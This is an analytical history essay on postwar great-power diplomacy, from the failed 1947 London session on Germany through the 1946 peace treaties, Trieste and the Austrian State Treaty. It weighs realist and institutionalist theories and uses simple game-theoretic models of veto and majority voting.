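Moscow's experts did not expect the second chance to succeed. On 1 November Semyonov and Smirnov (1947), in *Memorandum from V. Semyonov and A. Smirnov to Comrade V.M. Molotov*, advised that the British and American position on reparations, the Ruhr and economic unity ruled out agreement on the main issues. They suggested that Molotov restate Soviet principles that the other side could not easily accept or reject, which would make it harder to create a West German state as a "satellite of the British-American bloc". They also saw no proof yet that the West had decided on a final break.

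By the time the session opened on 25 November, the American aid programme that Marshall had proposed in June had divided Europe. The Soviet Union had made its neighbours stay out. The ministers spent two days on the agenda and more than a week on procedure and on Austria. They argued over whether twenty-five or fifty-five states should belong to a conference that would be kept informed about progress on the treaty, and over whether China should help convene the peace conference. They agreed on how the peace conference would vote, although no one had drafted the treaty.

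On 5 December Marshall asked the other ministers to drop generalities. The State Department's *The United States Delegation at the Council of Foreign Ministers* (1947), a series of daily telegrams, records Bidault, Bevin and Molotov each repeating the position he had taken in Moscow. Marshall asked whether the Soviet Union would refuse German unity until Germany had paid the ten billion dollars in reparations. Molotov answered three days later with a written proposal that also asked the others to annul the merger of the American and British zones. He said unity did not depend on reparations, but the ministers should consider the two together. According to the State Department, Lord Pakenham, sitting in for a sick Bevin, replied that Britain had never accepted the figure and could not consider it now.

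The Western ministers had already discussed how the session might end. Over dinner at the American embassy on 7 December, Bevin and Bidault said they hardly minded whether the break came over procedure or substance. Marshall, however, predicted in a cable to Washington, *The Secretary of State to the Acting Secretary of State* (1947), that the American public would applaud a break and have second thoughts later. He therefore wanted it to come over substance, with clear evidence that the West had done its best. The three had begun to plan for failure, as the Soviet officials had five weeks earlier. This does not prove that they were trying to wreck the session, since they also agreed to study any complete Soviet paper.

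On 10 December, Marshall asked the ministers to rule that from 1 January nothing should leave Germany without fair payment, apart from the capital equipment already agreed as reparations. By his figures, reported in the Press's *General Marshall's Speech* (1947), the Soviet Union was taking 500 million dollars' worth of assets a year out of eastern Germany, while the United States and Britain were putting 700 million a year into the west. Molotov rejected the proposal. He also refused to disclose what the Soviet Union had removed unless the others first accepted its claims, as Bevin told the House of Commons in a statement printed in Hansard (1947). Bevin said he would still consider reparations from current production once Germany could balance its payments, but could not commit Britain to a sum without seeing the accounts.

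Rough arithmetic shows how little room there was for a deal. Marshall put the Soviet demand at $15 billion in 1947 dollars, or about $830 million a year until 1965. If the Soviet Union was already drawing $500 million a year from its own zone, a treaty on its terms would have brought in perhaps $330 million more each year. In return, it would have had to open the zone to Western traders, officials and newspapers. Supplying the extra goods from the western zones could have raised the British and American bill by almost half. These are Marshall's figures, and he had an interest in them. But even if they were far off, both sides could do tolerably well without a treaty, because the Soviet Union had its reparations and the Western powers had the Ruhr.

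The two sides also disagreed about the order of the steps. The West wanted open boundaries first and would discuss annual deliveries once Germany could pay its way, while Moscow wanted the deliveries settled before it opened any boundaries. Whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other to follow.

On 15 December Marshall said that continuing would serve no useful purpose and suggested adjourning. Papers Past's *Foreign Ministers Reach Deadlock* quotes him blaming a "fundamental difference" over reparations. The ministers set no date for another meeting because the Western governments saw no use in one and did not want to hold up recovery in their zones while they waited. Bevin told the Commons that Britain could not go on bearing the cost for ever. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, December 19, 1947* (1947), the American military governor was already going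 ahead with a new currency when Marshall reported to Truman's cabinet that day.

Marshall also told the cabinet that the Soviets wanted a German government they could dictate to, and Semyonov and Smirnov feared much the same of the Americans. These similar fears are the realists' best evidence. By the end of 1947 each side cared less about what Germany might do than about which side it would join, and neither would risk losing the whole country when it was sure of a part.

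France fits the two-power picture less well. At Moscow, Bidault agreed with Molotov about special control of the Ruhr and disagreed with Bevin. He moved towards the Americans partly because Molotov would not support the French claim to the Saar, so the Soviet Union lost a possible partner over a small territory. The near-agreement on a constitution is also hard for realists to explain, though constitutions are easy to agree on in outline, and Stalin never had to say who would oversee the vote count.

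### The concert that did not last

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who shared many realist assumptions, thought the theory left out the cooperation that can follow very large wars. In *From Balance to Concert* (1985), he argued that the victors over a state that has tried to dominate the continent sometimes form a concert, in which great powers hold back from exploiting one another and manage their disputes together. He counted three concerts: 1815 to 1854 (though it was strong only until about 1822), 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946.

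His explanation uses the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Call the payoff from mutual cooperation *R*, from exploiting a trusting partner *T*, from mutual conflict *P*, and from being exploited *S*. A government that thinks its partner will cooperate with probability *p* does better by cooperating, in a single round, if

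*p*(*R* − *T*) > (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*).

In ordinary times *T* is larger than *R* and *P* is larger than *S*, so this condition never holds. A great war raises *R*, because the allies can keep the beaten enemy down together, and lowers *T*, because weakening an ally now helps that enemy. It also lowers *P*, because everyone dreads another war, and raises *S*, because an ally's gains look less dangerous than before. If *R* ends up above *T*, a government that trusts its partner enough does better by cooperating. Once the allies no longer fear the old enemy, *T* rises again.

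On this account, the victors of 1945 cooperated only briefly because Germany had been defeated too completely to remain a common threat. After 1815, France was still strong enough that fear of it held the victors together. Bevin warned in May 1946 that dividing Germany would remove "the one factor which might hold us and the Russians together". The Moscow session partly supports this account. France still feared a German revival, but Marshall was more afraid that the European economy would collapse, and a treaty against German aggression did not address that danger.

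Jervis therefore does more to help the realists explain when great powers cooperate than to criticize them. His evidence is thin, as he knew, and he allowed that the two twentieth-century concerts may never really have existed. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, notes that other scholars have found concerts in the years after 1925, in the détente between Washington and Moscow, and in the early meetings of the G7. If the term covers all of these, a concert can form without a great war.

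### Institutions that did hold

G. John Ikenberry, also an American political scientist, made a more direct challenge in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that a state that comes out of a war far stronger than the rest can dominate them, leave them to themselves, or accept institutions that limit its own freedom. It may choose the limits because its advantage will not last, and rules that the others accept now may keep benefiting it later. Weaker states accept the bargain because they fear being dominated or abandoned. Democracies can make such bargains more easily because outsiders can watch them argue and lobby them.

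Ikenberry found two settlements after 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union settled into a balance of power, while the Western democracies bound themselves together. The Western settlement began before the Cold War, with the agreements on money and lending negotiated at Bretton Woods in 1944. The London session shows this difference. Bevin and Marshall gave figures for what they had taken from their zones, but Molotov would not, so the others could not have checked a Soviet promise.

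The Western institutions also dealt with the problem the ministers had failed to solve. Under agreements signed in Paris in October 1954, West Germany joined the North Atlantic alliance, put its troops under allied command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Britain promised to keep forces on the continent. The alliance decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, yet it has not deadlocked as the Council of Foreign Ministers did.

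Realists answer that these states faced the Soviet army and had American financial support. Mearsheimer likewise explains NATO as a product of Europe's division into two blocs. That accounts well for the alliance's first forty years, but less well for the years since. In 1993, two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, Waltz wrote that NATO's years were numbered. By 2024 its membership had doubled to thirty-two. Its members may have kept it for other reasons, including a renewed fear of Russia, but that fear was slight for most of the 1990s.

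Realists also have to explain why governments spend so much effort on bodies that, on their view, make no difference. Mearsheimer thought that American policymakers disliked realism and found institutions more congenial. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found the idea that policymakers were collectively deluded about institutions hard to square with the influence of realist ideas on policy. Ruggie (1995) added that the Americans who promoted the United Nations, the Atlantic alliance and European unification had to overcome realist opponents each time. This shows they believed in institutions, though they could still have been wrong about what institutions achieve.

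### Austria, from deadlock to treaty

Austria is a cleaner test of this view, because the same four governments negotiated over it for years under the same unanimity rule and eventually agreed on a treaty. In 1943 the three main Allies had promised to restore its independence. In 1947 alone, according to the State Department, the deputies for Austria met 63 times and a special commission in Vienna met 85 times without reaching agreement on a treaty.

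Money was the main obstacle to an Austrian treaty. Potsdam had given the Soviet Union the German assets in eastern Austria, and the Soviet authorities counted as German almost everything Germany had absorbed after annexing Austria in 1938. They ran oil wells and factories outside Austrian law. Moscow also supported a Yugoslav claim to Austrian territory, which The Spectator (1947) called untenable. In London, the three Western powers accepted a compromise on the assets, but the Soviet Union did not.

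By June 1949 the ministers had nearly solved this. Stalin had quarrelled with Yugoslavia and stopped backing its claim, and in Paris the four agreed that Austria would pay 150 million dollars over six years for most of the assets. Some American officers were reluctant to leave a weak country undefended, but by the autumn Washington was ready to sign. The Soviet side then raised new obstacles, including a bill for dried peas it had supplied to Vienna in 1945. It had a strong reason to stall, because the peace treaties with Hungary and Romania let it keep troops there only to guard its supply lines to Austria, and an Austrian treaty would have ended that right.

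Stalin died in March 1953. In February 1954 Molotov still insisted on keeping troops in Austria until there was a German treaty. A year later he dropped the condition, after Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, had overruled him. In April 1955 an Austrian delegation went to Moscow and agreed that Austria would become neutral like Switzerland. The four powers and Austria signed the State Treaty in Vienna on 15 May. The day before, the Soviet Union and its allies had signed the Warsaw Pact, which gave Soviet troops a new reason to stay in Hungary and Romania.

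Austria still had to pay 150 million dollars, though it could now pay in goods, with a separate delivery of oil. The voting rule was also the same, but Soviet aims had changed, which supports the view that those aims, not the rule, had blocked the treaty. Waltz's theory has more trouble explaining the treaty, because in 1955 there were still two great powers and they were still rivals. Their rivalry limited what they could agree on but did not determine it, and a new Soviet leader could decide that a neutral Austria was worth more than an occupied one.

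Both sides could accept neutrality in Austria, a country of seven million people. A neutral Germany worried them more, because it might have abandoned neutrality while it controlled the Ruhr. The years of otherwise fruitless meetings did help in Austria, where the ambassadors in Vienna started from the draft that the deputies had left in 1949 and finished the text in less than two weeks.

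## What the ministers could settle: the five peace treaties

The ministers failed to agree on Germany only a few months after their one real success. During 1946 they wrote peace treaties for the minor Axis states (Italy, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Finland) under the same unwritten unanimity rule. These treaties are the main evidence against the claim that the postwar machinery never worked. How strong that evidence is depends on why the four powers could agree and how well the terms held after the signing.

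### Paris in the spring

The deputies began drafting in January and left the hard questions to the ministers, who joined them in Paris on 25 April. Time's *The Nations Obstacle Race* counted 26 sessions in 22 days and only three agreements. The ministers had settled the preamble to the Italian treaty, confirmed some Balkan borders they had informally agreed on a year before, and loosened Italy's armistice a little. The armistice change annoyed the Italians, who wanted a full treaty.

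Byrnes opened by asking Molotov whether Soviet policy was a search for security or for expansion, and Molotov let the question pass. Stalin read the report and told Molotov to attack next time. So after dinner at the Soviet embassy on 5 May, Molotov and Vyshinsky accused the United States of imperialist expansion and warned that the Soviet press had plenty of material on the subject. Bohlen, who was there, thought they did it because the Americans would not make a deal over Trieste. Pechatnov thinks Molotov was mainly responding to Stalin's reprimand, which the Americans knew nothing about.

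Back home, Byrnes told radio listeners that the four powers had until 1 or 15 July to call the peace conference. Otherwise the United States would take the treaties to all fifty-one members of the General Assembly, where the Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes. This gave the Soviets a reason to finish the treaties, though they may already have wanted to. Before the second round, the American ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviet side was as anxious as Washington to avoid a complete break.

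By then the Potsdam formula hardly restricted who drafted the treaties. All four powers drafted the economic and military clauses for Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, according to *The Conference of Paris* (1947), the New Zealand delegation's report to its parliament. They did the same for the Finnish treaty, even though Moscow had assigned it to Britain and the Soviet Union.

### Trieste

Trieste, a port at the head of the Adriatic, had belonged to Austria-Hungary until Italy took it after the First World War. Most people in the city spoke Italian, while most in the surrounding countryside spoke Slovene or Croat. Yugoslav troops arrived first in May 1945, but the British and Americans made them withdraw and held the city from then on. The Yugoslavs occupied the land to the south and east.

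Yugoslavia claimed the city and nearly all the surrounding region as its due for its wartime sacrifices, and the Soviet Union supported it. The United States and Britain wanted Italy to keep the city and the Italian towns on the west coast of Istria, the peninsula to the south. After months of study, a commission of experts from the four powers agreed on the facts but proposed four different borders. The French experts drew their line between the others, aiming for an "ethnic equilibrium" with about as many Italians under Yugoslav rule as Slavs under Italian rule.

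Molotov first tried a trade, telling Byrnes at the dinner of 5 May that Yugoslavia would give up its reparations from Italy in return for Trieste. Byrnes answered that the United States would not hand over a mostly Italian city as a favour to an ally. In June Byrnes and Bevin accepted the French line as a basis for discussion and offered to put the port under international control. The French suggested doing the same with the whole city. At another dinner, on 21 June, Byrnes said he had run out of ideas and it was Molotov's turn. Molotov told Stalin he thought it was too early to show his hand and was pressing Byrnes for more.

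Stalin overruled him. In a cable of 23 June, which Pechatnov published, he wrote that "we must not derail" the session because of Trieste, and gave Molotov three positions to take up in order:

1. Yugoslavia would govern Trieste under international guarantees, as Lithuania had governed the largely German port of Memel between the wars.
2. The port would be international, and Yugoslavia and Italy would rule the city jointly. This was an idea of Palmiro Togliatti, the Italian Communist leader.
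3. As a last resort, Trieste would become a free city like Danzig, which had belonged to neither Germany nor Poland and had been under the protection of the League of Nations.

Stalin attached two conditions. The others had to agree on the remaining questions, including Bulgaria, and the border between Italy and Yugoslavia had to follow the French line or run west of it.

Molotov worked through Stalin's fallback positions in order. Byrnes resisted the Memel plan, and the Western ministers also rejected Molotov's next proposal, dual sovereignty modelled on Andorra. On 3 July the four agreed that Trieste and a strip of coast around it would become a Free Territory, with the French line as its eastern border. The Free Territory was Stalin's last fallback, and the French line was his minimum border. The Western powers, apparently without knowing it, had got everything he was prepared to concede.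 They had compromised too, since they had wanted Trieste to be Italian.

Neither of Stalin's historical models was encouraging. Germany had seized Memel in March 1939 and Danzig that September.

In London nine months earlier, Stalin had forbidden compromise while Molotov looked for a deal. This time Stalin was more willing to settle than Molotov, perhaps because he had already won recognition of Romania's government and only Yugoslavia would have to give something up. In May he had hinted to Tito, the Yugoslav leader, that this might happen.

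### Italy's colonies and Italy's bill

The ministers settled Trieste, Italy's reparations and the future of its African colonies together. The New Zealand delegates called the result "one interlocking bargain".

Molotov had come to Paris with a new version of the Soviet claim to a colony, proposing a joint trusteeship with a Soviet administrator and an Italian deputy. No one accepted it, although Moscow secretly asked the Italian and French Communist leaders to help. In May he gave up the demand for a merchant-fleet base. The next month he accepted a French proposal to leave the colonies under Italian trusteeship, and tried to trade this concession for a Yugoslav Trieste. In the end the ministers agreed only that Italy would lose its sovereignty over the colonies. The four powers would decide what to do with them within a year of the treaty taking effect, and if they could not, they would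 accept whatever the General Assembly recommended.

The Soviet Union wanted 100 million dollars in reparations from Italy. The United States objected that it would in effect be paying, because Italy was living on American aid. Byrnes moved closer to the figure in May but did not commit himself. In July Molotov made Soviet consent to the peace conference conditional on the 100 million. He told Stalin that he would let the session collapse over the money if necessary, because the other ministers would look bad for refusing a modest demand. He expected them to give way rather than risk this, and they did.

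Italy would pay the Soviet Union reparations over seven years, partly in surplus arms-making machinery and Italian assets in the Balkans and Hungary. It would deliver nothing from current production for the first two years, and the Soviet Union would supply, on commercial terms, the imported materials that Italian factories needed to fill Soviet orders. The ministers settled the question of payment from current production for Italy in a few weeks. In 1947 they deadlocked over whether Germany, where the sum was a hundred times larger, should pay this way while the Western powers fed it.

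### Twenty-one nations and two kinds of majority

The peace conference opened in the Luxembourg Palace on 29 July. The ministers gave it drafts with 196 agreed clauses and 35 still in dispute. The conference could only make recommendations, and the four powers had promised one another to defend the agreed clauses and vote against any amendment to them that one of the four disliked.

The delegates then spent two weeks on the voting rules. According to the U.S. State Department's *Organization and Procedure of the Peace Conference*, the ministers had suggested a simple majority for procedure and a two-thirds majority for everything else, including recommendations. New Zealand moved that a simple majority should always be enough. The conference consisted of the Soviet Union, five states that almost always voted with it (Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia), thirteen that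 usually voted with Washington, and Belgium and Norway, which leaned toward the West.

Arithmetic explains the New Zealand motion. If Moscow opposed an amendment to an agreed clause, the four powers and the five other eastern states would cast nine votes against it, leaving twelve delegations. Even if all twelve voted in favour, they would fall two short of the fourteen needed for two-thirds, but they would have one more than the eleven needed for a simple majority. Whether the small states could pass such an amendment therefore depended on the voting rule.

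According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, Molotov claimed that Australia was leading an "Anglo-Saxon" group that wanted a permanent voting advantage. The New Zealand motion failed on 6 August by eleven votes to nine, with Ethiopia abstaining and none of the four powers voting for it. At that point the eastern delegations wanted a two-thirds majority for any amendment to the rules, and delegates spent hours debating whether deciding that a matter needed a two-thirds majority itself required one.

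Britain proposed a compromise under which the conference could make recommendations by either a two-thirds or a simple majority, and the ministers would consider both kinds. It passed by fifteen votes to six, which was more than two-thirds, but Molotov now argued that the rules needed unanimity.

Byrnes lost patience at the plenary session of 9 August. According to the U.S. State Department's *Verbatim Record*, he said that some ministers had insisted on the unanimity rule over the past year "to block action". He had a point about the past year, but the American delegation had also promised to vote against amendments that Moscow disliked. That promise was a unanimity rule too, and he was not proposing to drop it.

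The French diplomat Maurice Couve de Murville told the same meeting how little was at stake. France had proposed that a recommendation passed by a simple majority should go to the ministers whenever a state that had voted for it asked. The Soviet Union had accepted this, but most of the others had rejected it in favour of the British text, which sent every such recommendation automatically. He said he still did not understand their reasons. The conference then adopted its rules by fifteen votes to four, with Poland and Czechoslovakia abstaining.

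Because of this argument, most of the commissions were still on the first articles of their treaties in September. The General Assembly was due to open, so the conference had to finish. Some speeches had lasted three hours with translation, but from 26 September each delegation could speak on a question for only ten minutes, and then for five more. The New Zealanders thought many good proposals failed almost unread. They also noticed that one of the few compromises that pleased everybody came from a subcommittee on Hungary that met without the press.

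Both claimants to Trieste rejected the ministers' bargain. Ivanoe Bonomi, for Italy, objected that the Free Territory would contain 226,000 Italians and 50,000 Slavs, which upset the balance that justified the French line. He asked for western Istria to be added to the Territory. The Yugoslavs replied that balancing numbers only meant "equality of injustice", and that a border following the settlement of the countryside would give them the city's surroundings and an outlet to the sea. The delegates rejected the Yugoslav amendment to move the border west by thirteen votes to five, and a South African amendment close to what Italy wanted by twelve to six. The promise among the four powers had worked as intended, and the bargain of 3 July survived unchanged.

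The Yugoslavs said they would not sign, and in September they threatened to walk out. Molotov told Stalin that this was poorly thought through, since British and American troops would then stay in Trieste and Yugoslavia would be worse off than under the compromise. Moscow talked them out of leaving, but they still boycotted the closing session.

### New York

The conference sent the ministers 53 recommendations passed by two-thirds majorities and 41 passed by smaller majorities. According to the U.S. State Department's *Scope of Coverage*, the ministers adopted 47 of the first group (89 per cent) and 24 of the second (59 per cent) when they met in New York that November and December.

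These figures mostly measure how often Molotov accepted a Western text after the majority had endorsed it, so they don't prove that the small states had influence. Most of the recommendations of substance concerned the 35 open clauses, where the conference had usually chosen the American or British draft over the Soviet one. Molotov still accepted Western texts more often than he had led anyone to expect. On 14 October he had told the conference that he would refuse even some of the two-thirds recommendations, naming international control of the Danube and the border between Greece and Bulgaria.

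Molotov refused to make concessions for the first weeks in New York. Byrnes wrote in his memoir *Speaking Frankly* (1947) that he finally told Molotov in private that perhaps they should admit failure and go home without treaties. Molotov urged him not to be hasty, and then began to concede. The final Bulgarian treaty banned fortifications that could fire into Greece, and the Balkan treaties promised free navigation on the Danube.

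The ministers divided the remaining reparations in the same way. The conference had recommended that Bulgaria pay 125 million dollars to Greece and Yugoslavia. The Soviet Union, which was Bulgaria's protector and had asked for nothing itself, wanted a much lower figure. The ministers agreed on 70 million, with 45 million going to Greece and 25 million to Yugoslavia. Italy would pay Greece 105 million and Yugoslavia 125 million. Greece, which had Western support, and Yugoslavia, which had Soviet support, would therefore each receive 150 million from the two countries together. These round totals were probably deliberate. The ministers could reduce Bulgaria's payments to suit Moscow because Italy's payments could make up the difference.

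The ministers also had to write a constitution for Trieste, and had given the conference four different drafts. The Western powers wanted a strong governor, because they expected the Yugoslavs to dominate a weak one. The Soviet Union wanted an elected assembly to hold most of the power. The ministers settled on a governor with considerable powers. The Security Council would appoint him after consulting Italy and Yugoslavia, and he could not be a citizen of either country.

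The texts were complete by 6 December. The signing was delayed until 10 February 1947 to give the editors and translators time, and the treaties took effect on 15 September.

| State | Reparations (million dollars) | Main territorial terms | Army limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 360: Yugoslavia 125, Greece 105, Soviet Union 100, Ethiopia 25, Albania 5 | Gives up its colonies; most of its north-eastern border region goes to Yugoslavia, the Dodecanese islands to Greece and some Alpine villages to France; Trieste becomes a Free Territory | 250,000, including military police |
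| Romania | 300, all to the Soviet Union | Recovers northern Transylvania from Hungary; Bessarabia and northern Bukovina stay Soviet | 120,000 |
| Hungary | 300: Soviet Union 200, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia 100 | Returns to its borders of early 1938 and cedes three more villages to Czechoslovakia | 65,000 |
| Bulgaria | 70: Greece 45, Yugoslavia 25 | Gives back Greek and Yugoslav land; keeps southern Dobruja, which it got from Romania in 1940 | 55,000 |
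| Finland | 300, all to the Soviet Union | Confirms its losses of 1940 and cedes Petsamo on the Arctic coast; leases a naval base near Helsinki to the Soviet Union | 34,400 |

The Soviet Union was to receive 900 million of the 1,330 million dollars. The United States, Britain and France claimed none of it.

### Why these treaties were possible

Money is easy to divide. If one side wants 125 million and the other wants much less, they can agree on any amount in between. Borders can also move a few miles, and army limits can be set at any number. The ministers even found a compromise on Trieste, which they agreed to make a free territory instead of giving it to Italy or Yugoslavia.

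They could also trade one question for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moscow would lose 3 by giving up a Yugoslav Trieste and the Western powers would gain 5, while the Western powers would lose 3 by agreeing to the payment from Italy and Moscow would gain 5. Neither side would have made its concession alone, but each would gain 2 if they made both at once. Signing made such an exchange fairly safe because all the main promises came into force together, whereas on Germany one side would have had to go first.

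Both sides also wanted treaties. The Western powers were eager to end the occupation of Italy and to give its government something to show for changing sides in 1943. The Soviet Union wanted the world to accept the governments it had helped into power in Romania and Bulgaria, and it is hard to call a government illegitimate after signing a peace treaty with it. Moscow was less eager to give up its controls there. When the Western powers proposed during the conference to close the Allied commission in Italy, Molotov suggested also closing those in the Balkans, Hungary and Finland, but Stalin told him to wait.

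A realist would say that the treaties only formalized what the armies had already established. Western troops were in Italy and Soviet troops in the Balkans, and each side accepted the other's control. This is largely true of Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and it explains why the ministers settled those treaties so quickly once the dispute over recognition was over.

This is less true of the rest. British and American troops held Pola, a mostly Italian port at the tip of Istria, and handed it to Yugoslavia when the treaty took effect. They left the rest of Italy, apart from Trieste, by mid-December 1947, within the ninety days allowed, and Soviet troops left Bulgaria that month too. The powers kept these promises even though it meant giving up territory they held. But the treaties allowed Soviet troops to stay in Hungary and Romania to guard the supply route to Austria, so nobody found out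 whether Stalin would have kept a promise to leave there. Marshal Zhukov had warned the Soviet leadership in May 1946 that the Americans wanted Soviet troops out of Germany first, then Poland, and finally the Balkans.

### Promises that needed further cooperation

The treaties with Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary required each government to guarantee everyone freedom of expression, worship, political opinion and public meeting. All three countries soon became one-party states. In November 1947 Romania sentenced Iuliu Maniu, who had led its largest opposition party, to life imprisonment. In February 1949 a Hungarian court sentenced Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the country's Catholic church, to life imprisonment, and Bulgaria put fifteen Protestant pastors on trial shortly afterwards. Accused of violating the treaties, the governments answered that they were suppressing fascists, as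 another clause required.

The delegates in Paris had foreseen quarrels about what the treaties meant. An unofficial Romanian group had lobbied them about vague wording in many clauses, according to a page of the New Zealand report in the National Library of New Zealand. The Western powers had wanted to send unresolved disputes to the International Court of Justice, and the Soviet Union had wanted to leave them to the three powers' ambassadors in the country concerned. Under the compromise, the ambassadors would have two months to settle a dispute. Either party could then take it to a commission of three, with one member named by each party and a third chosen jointly. If the parties could not agree on the third member within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. A decision by two of the three members would bind both parties.

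In 1949 the United States and Britain started the procedure, but the Soviet ambassadors would not take part. The two governments then named their members of the commissions, but Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania refused to name theirs. In October the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.

On 30 March 1950 the court held, by eleven votes to three, that disputes existed under the treaties and that the three governments had to appoint their members, but they still did not. On 18 July it held, by eleven votes to two, that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member without them to let a commission of two decide the case. The treaties let him act when the parties disagreed about the third member, but only after both had named their own. The court said its duty was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them".

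John Read, the Canadian judge, dissented. He thought the parties had meant the procedure to work, and that a government should not be able to defeat it by breaking its own obligation. This is a persuasive reading of what the Western negotiators wanted. But the Soviet Union had resisted compulsory judgment in 1946 and accepted a text that let a government avoid judgment by doing nothing. The majority gave that text its plain meaning. The three governments had no formal veto, but they got the same result by not answering a letter. In November 1950 the General Assembly condemned their refusal, and the cases ended there.

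The Free Territory of Trieste failed for a similar reason. The ministers sent its statute to the Security Council in December 1946, with a letter listed in the record of the Council's *Ninety-first Meeting* (1947). On 10 January 1947 the Council accepted responsibility for the territory's independence. It then had to appoint a governor, which required the permanent members to agree, so the ministers had passed the question from one body with a unanimity rule to another. Each side rejected the other's candidates. British and American troops went on running the city, and Yugoslav troops went on running the zone to the south.

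In March 1948 the United States, Britain and France announced that they wanted the whole territory to go back to Italy. Italians were to vote a month later, and the three governments feared that the Communists and their Socialist allies might win. Stalin broke with Tito that summer and no longer had a reason to support Yugoslav claims. By 1949 the Soviet Union was pressing the Security Council to appoint a governor, a Swiss colonel whom the British themselves had once suggested, and the Western members withheld their votes. On 5 October 1954 Italy and Yugoslavia agreed in London, with Britain and the United States, to divide the territory. Italy got the zone with the city and Yugoslavia got the other, with small changes to the line between them. The new border was close to the line the two armies had drawn in June 1945. Italy and Yugoslavia made it final by treaty in 1975.

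The four powers did not agree on Italy's colonies by their deadline of September 1948, so the question went to the General Assembly, as they had arranged in advance. In May 1949 the Assembly considered a British and Italian plan to divide Libya into trusteeships, including an Italian one in Tripolitania. The Italian trusteeship failed by a single vote, which Libyans credit to the delegate of Haiti, one of the two countries whose interest in the peace treaties Molotov had questioned in London. In November the Assembly voted for an independent Libya by the start of 1952. The Soviet Union and France abstained, but neither could have blocked the decision, and neither tried to go back on its promise to accept it. Libya became independent on 24 December 1951.

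## Would majority voting have worked better?

The General Assembly settled Libya's future by a vote that no great power could block, and critics of the veto wanted the Security Council to make more of its decisions this way. But Libya was an easy case, because the four powers had agreed beforehand to accept the result. A great power that has made no such promise can ignore a vote it loses or leave the organization.

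### The price of leaving

Suppose the possible settlements of a dispute lie on a line from 0 to 10, and a government loses one point for each step between the actual settlement and the one it wants. Most members want 7, one great power wants 1, and the status quo is 3. The great power can leave the organisation, but it would lose 2 points through reduced influence and bad publicity. Once it has left, the others cannot make it change anything.

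Under majority rule the members choose 7. If the great power stays and complies, it loses 6. If it leaves, it keeps 3, which is two steps from what it wants, and loses another 2 by leaving. Its total loss is then 4, so it is better off leaving. Under a veto it blocks the proposal, keeps 3 and stays, losing only 2.

| What happens | Settlement for the great power | Its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule; it stays and complies | 7 | 6 |
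| Majority rule; it leaves | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Majority rule; the others stop just short of 5 | Just under 5 | Just under 4 |
| Veto | 3 | 2 |

The veto keeps every great power in the Council but leads to deadlock, while majority voting allows decisions but leads an outvoted great power to leave. Neither rule binds a great power to a seven-vote majority it opposes.

A majority that looks ahead can do a little better. The great power is better off staying as long as it loses less than 4, so the others could pass a settlement just short of 5 and keep it in. They would gain almost two steps, because the penalty for leaving is two steps and a majority can't push a reluctant member further than that without losing it.

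Governments in the European Community had much to lose by leaving and wanted similar things. In practice they decided by unanimity until the Single European Act, signed in the 1980s, introduced qualified majority voting, which requires a large majority but not every government. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, credits the change with hundreds of new laws and a single market within five years. No government walked out, but all of them had wanted the single market and had agreed to the new rule.

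The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term veto player for anyone whose agreement a change requires. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their preferences, the fewer changes all of them will prefer to the present state. In the example there are none, because any step up from 3 hurts the great power and any step down hurts the majority. If the present state were 9, both sides would prefer anything between 5 and 9, and the veto would do little harm. The five peace treaties of 1947 were closer to this second case, since nobody wanted to live under the armistices forever. On Germany, by contrast, each side already held something it could tolerate.

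Tsebelis also shows that a veto player whose wishes lie between those of two others makes no difference to the outcome. On most questions that divided Moscow and Washington in 1946 and 1947, Britain, France and China stood between them or close to the Americans, so abolishing those three vetoes would have changed little. Colonial questions were an exception. France vetoed the commission for Indonesia even though the United States and the Soviet Union had both voted for it.

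Tsebelis doesn't call it good or bad when a system makes change difficult. He repeats in *Veto Players* (2002) that this depends on whether one likes the status quo. Franco, for example, presumably liked the status quo in June 1946.

### Obeying a vote one has lost

Tsebelis wrote mostly about national governments and the European Union, where the losers of a vote usually obey the law. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the economists Maggi and Morelli (2003) asked what voting rule suits members whom nobody can force to comply. In their basic model, an action works only if every member takes part. Unanimity requires only that the members find out whether they all want to act, while majority rule also requires the losers to act against their own interest, which they will do only if they expect to gain enough later.

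In their two-member illustration, acting brings each member a benefit of 1. It costs 0.5 to a member who favours the action and 1.2 to one who opposes it. If they disagree and act anyway, the member in favour gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.2. Before they know which side they will be on, both should prefer a rule under which they act whenever either wants to.

The difficulty is that a member that loses a vote may refuse to act. Suppose, as an added assumption, that each of the two members favours half of all proposals and decides independently. Acting whenever either member wants to brings each of them 0.2 a round on average, against 0.125 under unanimity. By refusing to act, the loser avoids a loss of 0.2 today, but if that ends the cooperation, it gives up an average of 0.2 in every later round. It does at least as well by complying if it values each round at least half as much as the one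 before. If today's issue is ten times as large as usual and later ones are ordinary, refusing avoids a loss of 2, and the loser will comply only if it values each round at about 91 per cent or more of the one before.

Unanimity is the best voting rule when members care little about the future, and some form of majority rule is best when they care a lot. For members in between, Maggi and Morelli found that the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority rule on low-stakes ones. Evatt had proposed roughly this split at San Francisco.

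Their result helps him less than it seems to, because in the model no member knows in advance whether it will be in the majority, whereas in 1945 Stalin had a fair idea that he would usually be in the minority. A government that expects to lose nearly every vote has little future gain to protect, so it won't obey the majority, however patient it is. This fits Maggi and Morelli's finding that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to agree.

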